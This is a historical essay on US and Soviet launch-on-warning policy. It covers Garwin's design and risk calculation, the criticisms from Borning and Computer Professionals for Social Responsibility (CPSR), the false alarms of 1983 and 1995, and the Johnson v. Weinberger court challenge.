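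This is a serious argument, but deterrence of this kind requires only that the enemy cannot rule out a launch, not that the president order one on the evidence of sensors. A study for the Carter administration accepted that the capability might strengthen deterrence, but said that although the president could decide to retaliate within minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

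Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, designed a version of launch on warning meant to limit the damage from a mistake. The United States would switch the system on only if its submarines became vulnerable. If redundant infrared satellites then detected a massive attack, the country would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles. The response would be fixed in advance, so the national leadership would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command to arm, so a mistaken launch need not end in nuclear explosions.

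Garwin also calculated the risk that random electrical noise would imitate a launch code. He assumed a code of 20 digits, which allows 10²⁰ possibilities. Noise would probably produce fewer than one candidate signal a year, but he supposed 1,000 a minute, or about 5.3 × 10⁸ a year. The chance of an accidental match in any year is then

5.3 × 10⁸ ÷ 10²⁰ = 5.3 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 190 billion. Garwin expressed this as a loss of less than 0.1 seconds from the average human life. A simple check gives about the same figure. A person with 35 years left to live faces a total risk of 35 × 5.3 × 10⁻¹² and, if such a launch killed everyone, would lose 17.5 of those years on average. Multiplying the two gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ years, or a tenth of a second.

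Borning accepted the calculation as correct "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading because it left out everything else that could go wrong. A leader who believed a false alarm would send the genuine code, so the code's length would not prevent a mistaken launch. Von Hippel made the same distinction in 2024, when a critic answered his warning about mistaken launches by describing the safeguards against unauthorised ones.

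The sensors are therefore the weak point. In 1969 a White House analyst estimated that the new early-warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Several satellites could check one another, but Garwin's plan did not wait for radar. Borning objected that this abandoned dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack. Garwin's plan saved time, since waiting for radar uses up half the missiles' flight time.

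Borning also objected that the Soviet Union would detect 50 missiles coming and might retaliate. Soviet radar operators could not have known that the warheads were unarmed. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin said he hoped that the Soviet Union could also launch under attack, because otherwise its leaders might feel they had to strike first. A country confident that it can retaliate does have less reason to attack early. But if both sides were ready to launch on warning, the danger Borning described would be greater, because a mistaken launch of unarmed missiles could bring armed ones in return. Garwin also said that nobody should plan to rely on launch under attack. He regarded it as a last resort and would have preferred forces that were not vulnerable.

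Blair proposed the opposite approach, "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before retaliating. Submarines could survive that long. Borning thought this would make a crisis much more stable, but he was unsure whether the command system would survive to give the order. Supporters of launch on warning could fairly raise this objection.

### Forces already geared for launch

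Borning mostly discussed launch on warning as a policy the United States might adopt, but he also quoted Blair's testimony that American forces were already "operationally geared for launch on warning". Blair said this reflected low confidence that the forces could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He considered the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify relying on it this way.

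Declassified records in the National Security Archive support much of what he said. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. A launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before the November false alarm. A week later, Odom urged Brzezinski to have the option withdrawn. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" and that many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Brzezinski probably did not pass the memorandum on.

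Official policy was more cautious. A directive signed by President Reagan said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. But General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, said in a 1998 interview quoted by von Hippel that planners had found they could not guarantee the required destruction of enemy forces if the president rode out an attack. They therefore built a process that "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching first. Blair and Butler were both critics by the time they said these things, but they had worked at very different levels of the system and their accounts agree.

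### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite signalled the launch of an American ICBM, and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. The incident became public only in the 1990s, so Borning could not have used it. He wrote that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in this way.

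The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War, so it is closer to the combination Borning feared than either American alarm. Like the moon in 1960, the sun was a natural source of signals that the designers had not adequately allowed for. Because the fault was in the satellite system, a second kind of sensor was valuable in the way Borning described.

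It is less certain how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors could have consulted the radars. Scholars also disagree about Soviet policy. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet policy as the warning systems improved, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

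On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

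In 1995, a misplaced notice about a scientific rocket was enough to bring a warning to Russia's head of state, even though the radar worked properly and relations with the West were good. The procedures settled the matter in time, so not every false warning leads to disaster, but the same message would have been harder to dismiss in a crisis.

A real missile launch can be an accident rather than an attack. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a faulty guidance computer in a Minuteman III signaled to its operators on 10 January 1984 that the missile was starting its own launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied any real danger, but the procedure existed because the Air Force had not ruled out such a launch. If a Russian missile left its silo by accident, satellites and radars would both correctly detect it, so dual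 phenomenology would not reveal that the launch was a mistake.

### Launch postures and AI

In 2024 the United States still kept its silo-based missiles ready to launch under attack, and von Hippel expected their planned replacement, the Sentinel, to be kept ready too. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the country maintained this capability but did not rely on it for a credible response. That is close to Reagan's position four decades earlier, and it leaves open what a president would do with only a few minutes to decide.

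Under its published doctrine, revised in November 2024, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched against it or its allies. The National Security Archive considered President Vladimir Putin's October 2018 remarks strong evidence that Russia plans to strike back on warning.

Governments have also made commitments about AI. In its 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Leveson goes further and recommends keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

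Human control rules out the automatic launch that CPSR members feared most, but it doesn't give anyone more time or better information. In 1987 Borning was worried about "data fusion", the use of computers to merge reports from many sensors into one picture, because it left people less opportunity to check the results. In June 1980 officers became suspicious partly because the command posts were receiving different numbers. A system that combined those numbers into a consistent display could have hidden the discrepancy, even with a human making the final decision.

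## How CPSR members took the case to the public and the courts

CPSR members began taking their argument to the public more than four years before Borning's full article appeared. In 1982 they wrote an advertisement for the *San Jose Mercury News*, a Silicon Valley newspaper, warning that computer failure or human error, "singly or in combination, could accidentally trigger a nuclear war". By 1987, however, Borning thought an isolated error was probably not a primary risk.

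When CPSR registered as a non-profit organisation in 1983, its guidelines made education its main work and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation. Members therefore gave talks and wrote papers, often for people who knew little about computers.

### Lectures, papers and a slide show

CPSR members found a ready audience in the physicians' movement against nuclear war, and Borning and Smith both wrote papers for its congresses. Borning also gave a recorded lecture at Stanford in August 1983. That October, CPSR's chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, contributed a paper called "Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War" to a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

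Seven computer scientists and a linguist wrote the Madison paper. They completed a version for wider circulation in June 1984. It began with the military's use of computers and the causes of unreliability, then discussed military artificial intelligence and the implications of all this. Jeff Myers, a co-author, advertised it in Neumann's email digest in August 1985 as especially suited to people who "don't already know a lot about computing". He let anyone reproduce it, provided they left the text and credits unchanged.

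CPSR also produced a slide and audio show, "Reliability and Risk", which Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter took around the country. Berlin thought the public's enthusiasm for computers made it easier for the government to fund SDI, Reagan's missile shield. He pointed out that *Time* magazine had put the personal computer on its "man of the year" cover. People were hearing mostly good news about computers, and CPSR's speakers had to persuade them that some uses were dangerous.

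By 1987 the speakers were talking more about SDI than about launch on warning. According to Finn and DuPont, the packet CPSR used to train them that year described SDI as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. The two campaigns were closely related, because both concerned weapons that would be fired on the evidence of sensors, with little time for anyone to check it. The packet also stated that nobody could write trustworthy code of such complexity. This claim was firmer than the "considerable doubt" in Borning's article, and more open to McCarthy's complaint that critics were overstating what computer science could prove.

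Borning wrote a chapter for general readers in *Breakthrough*, a collection of essays by Soviet and Western scholars. The chapter has the same title as his article and opens with the missiles that appeared on SAC's display on 3 June 1980. It then covers the sources of failures, instructive examples and the prospects for improvement.

### Technical and moral objections

CPSR's members disagreed about what kind of objection the group was making. In August 1982 several of them discussed what had made Physicians for Social Responsibility effective, and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Smith wanted CPSR to concentrate on technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing, while the discussions Suchman led allowed for a moral objection.

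In the first newsletter, Suchman and fellow director John Larson wrote that local meetings were a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, they wrote, members would comment specifically on the part computers played in nuclear weapons and strategy.

CPSR's technical approach gave it an authority that other peace groups lacked. Many organisations questioned the ethics of the arms race, but Finn and DuPont think CPSR stood out because it questioned whether the computers were reliable. CPSR could also work with people who did not share its politics. For example, it circulated Parnas's reports on SDI, although he did not accept all of its objections to computers in nuclear weapons research.

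If computer errors are the only objection to launch on warning, a sufficiently reliable computer would make the policy acceptable. A purely technical objection also invites the suspicion McCarthy voiced, that the critics had political reasons for their position and had gone looking for technical ones.

Someone who objects on moral grounds to threatening millions of people with nuclear weapons will still object if the warning system works perfectly. But computer scientists have no special authority on that moral question, and members who agreed about software could easily have disagreed about deterrence. CPSR did not require its members to share a political ideology.

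In practice the two kinds of argument were hard to separate. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme for military artificial intelligence, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They made the technical point that such systems may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, and concluded that people should not use them to make decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence". That conclusion depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which software engineering cannot supply. Similarly, part of Berlin's argument against SDI was that the administration had not consulted Congress or its arms control advisers.

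Even technical criticism had consequences in a field that depended on military money. A major conference for computer professionals refused CPSR space for a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities. Researchers at Xerox PARC were better protected. Their managers did not support the activism but did not threaten anyone over it.

### Johnson's suit against the Secretary of Defense

The deployment of American cruise missiles in Britain prompted Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, to take the argument to court. On 29 February 1984, he filed a complaint against Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. He represented himself, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, and asked the court to declare a launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional in peacetime.

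Neumann's digest reproduced the main part of the complaint. Johnson defined the capability as any set of procedures under which the United States might respond to an electronically generated warning by launching nuclear missiles in retaliation before the "conclusively confirmed commencement of actual hostilities" with the country presumed responsible. The definition covered only "non-recoverable" missiles, so it excluded bombers, which SAC could call back.

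Johnson then argued that the time for a response was too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgement. This made the capability "essentially autonomous", he said, and created a substantial probability that a computer-related error would start a nuclear war. He claimed that this probability violated the Constitution because it surrendered Congress's power to declare war and took away the president's ability to command the armed forces. A second count cited the United Nations Charter, which obliges members to settle disputes without endangering peace.

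Johnson's argument depends mostly on the step from "too short" to "autonomous". Under the procedures of the time, a president would still have had to order the launch, so the computer would not literally have made the decision. His case is stronger if a hurried human decision based on a computer's warning counts as no decision at all. General Butler's later remark that the process "powerfully biased" the president towards launching somewhat supports this view, though a biased decision is still different from an automatic one.

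The District Court dismissed the complaint on 18 July 1984 under the political question doctrine, by which judges leave some disputes to Congress and the president. Because the case ended at this early stage, Johnson had no chance to prove that the computers were unreliable.

### The appeal hearing

The Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) is the transcript of the appeal hearing, which three judges held in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. Claudia Brisson, who now represented Johnson, said the judges had to treat his factual claims as true because the government had not answered them. She quoted the Hart and Goldwater report as evidence of thousands of false alerts a year. This was a weak use of the report because the senators had not blamed computer errors for any of the routine conferences.

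One judge soon directed Brisson to *Baker v. Carr*, the Supreme Court case that set out the tests for a political question. The first test is whether the Constitution clearly assigns the matter to another branch of government. Brisson compared Johnson's case with suits over the Vietnam War. Some courts had declined to intervene because Congress had, in effect, approved the war by funding it. She said Congress had given no such approval to launch on warning.

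The judges asked what a ruling would achieve. Brisson explained that Johnson sought only a declaration, not an injunction. She said that if he won, service members might feel able to testify about their actual orders, and a later suit could then seek an injunction. She accepted that approval by Congress would end the claim about declaring war, but maintained that even Congress could not make it lawful to hand the president's discretion to a computer.

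She had more trouble with the simpler question of whether the capability existed. Asked if Johnson alleged that it did, she answered, "Oh, we are." When pressed, she repeated Johnson's wording that it was openly threatened and certainly possible, and agreed that it was not implemented. She then said that it was in existence and that the complaint might need amending. The war plan had included a launch-under-attack option since 1979, but Johnson could describe the capability only from public reports.

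John Penrose, representing the government, argued that the case did not belong in court, whether or not the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious pro-slavery ruling of 1857. He did not defend the policy on its merits. He said that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that judges had no manageable standard for deciding such a case.

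Penrose met resistance too. When he said that presidents may commit forces to limited conflicts, a judge asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited. He replied that it would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," said the judge. Penrose also argued that if the military was acquiring the capability, Congress had approved it by funding it. He was told that an appropriation does not amount to approval. He conceded that, given the right facts, courts could decide whether a president was waging war without authority.

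A judge stated Johnson's theory more clearly than Brisson had. As the judge put it, if a computer would decide whether to strike, setting up the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions, and perhaps Congress had to make that decision.

But the judges also doubted that theory. One of them imagined foreign bombers approaching Pearl Harbor in about 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, and asked whether the president would have had to convene Congress before sending up interceptors. Penrose said no. The judge accepted "at face value" Johnson's claim that machines can make mistakes, but thought that the technology to respond might be a powerful deterrent. A judge also observed that every machine is fallible, including the automobile. CPSR's argument depended on the difference in consequences, which this comparison leaves out.

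Penrose's most vivid example was a submarine off Washington whose missile would land in three minutes. He said that under Johnson's theory, the Constitution would forbid the government to build any means of responding to such an attack. But the Pentagon's 1981 study had found that no launch decision could be made fast enough in that kind of attack, so launch on warning would have been least useful in the example Penrose used to defend it.

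The judges did not announce a decision at the hearing. Three years later, on 27 June 1988, the same court decided an appeal by Johnson against Weinberger, according to Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*. This was probably a second suit, because Judge Beezer, who wrote an opinion on Johnson's challenge to launch on warning, had not been on the 1985 panel. Neither appeal ended the policy.

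### Civil liberties and the end of the Cold War

CPSR grew quickly while it was making these arguments. In 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* called it the most interesting and fastest growing organisation of its kind. Membership peaked in 1988 and 1989 at 3,100 people in 21 chapters. This growth shows that the message appealed to computer professionals, although many of them probably joined because of SDI. It is not good evidence of whether anyone in government was listening.

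Members' interests had begun to spread well before the peak. As early as 1983, Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter complained of a drift away from "the nuclear issue". In the mid-1980s the newsletter's editors, looking for variety, began publishing articles on computers and civil liberties. Then the Cold War wound down, foundation funding dried up, and by 1991 membership had fallen to 2,100.

CPSR's leaders were divided over whether to continue the work on reliability, take up several causes or close down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group campaigning for rights online, helped settle the matter in 1990 when it gave CPSR $275,000 earmarked for civil liberties. It was the largest donation CPSR had ever received.

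Some early members objected. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wrote in 1991 that it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in the use of computers in critical systems, "particularly military ones". He wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk. Terry Winograd and Ornstein complained instead that civil liberties work relied on the knowledge of lawyers rather than computer scientists. Smith had made much the same point in the early 1980s, when he urged CPSR to speak about what its members knew.

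CPSR's newer work had a clearer effect on policy than its work on launch on warning. Its president, Eric Roberts, wrote in 1991 that CPSR's 1988 report had received public credit when the FBI dropped a plan to track people's movements through its national crime database. Roberts had an interest in claiming the success, but he could name a report and a decision that followed it. Nobody has produced a similar example for launch on warning. Finn and DuPont, who admire CPSR and describe several of its political successes, do not credit it with any change in launch policy.

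The policy also outlasted the campaign against it. In May 2000 George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, called the capability for "quick launch within minutes of warning" an unnecessary vestige of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive. He wanted as many weapons as possible taken off high alert. A year later, as president, he gave a speech on missile defence and cuts in nuclear weapons that did not mention the weapons' alert status.
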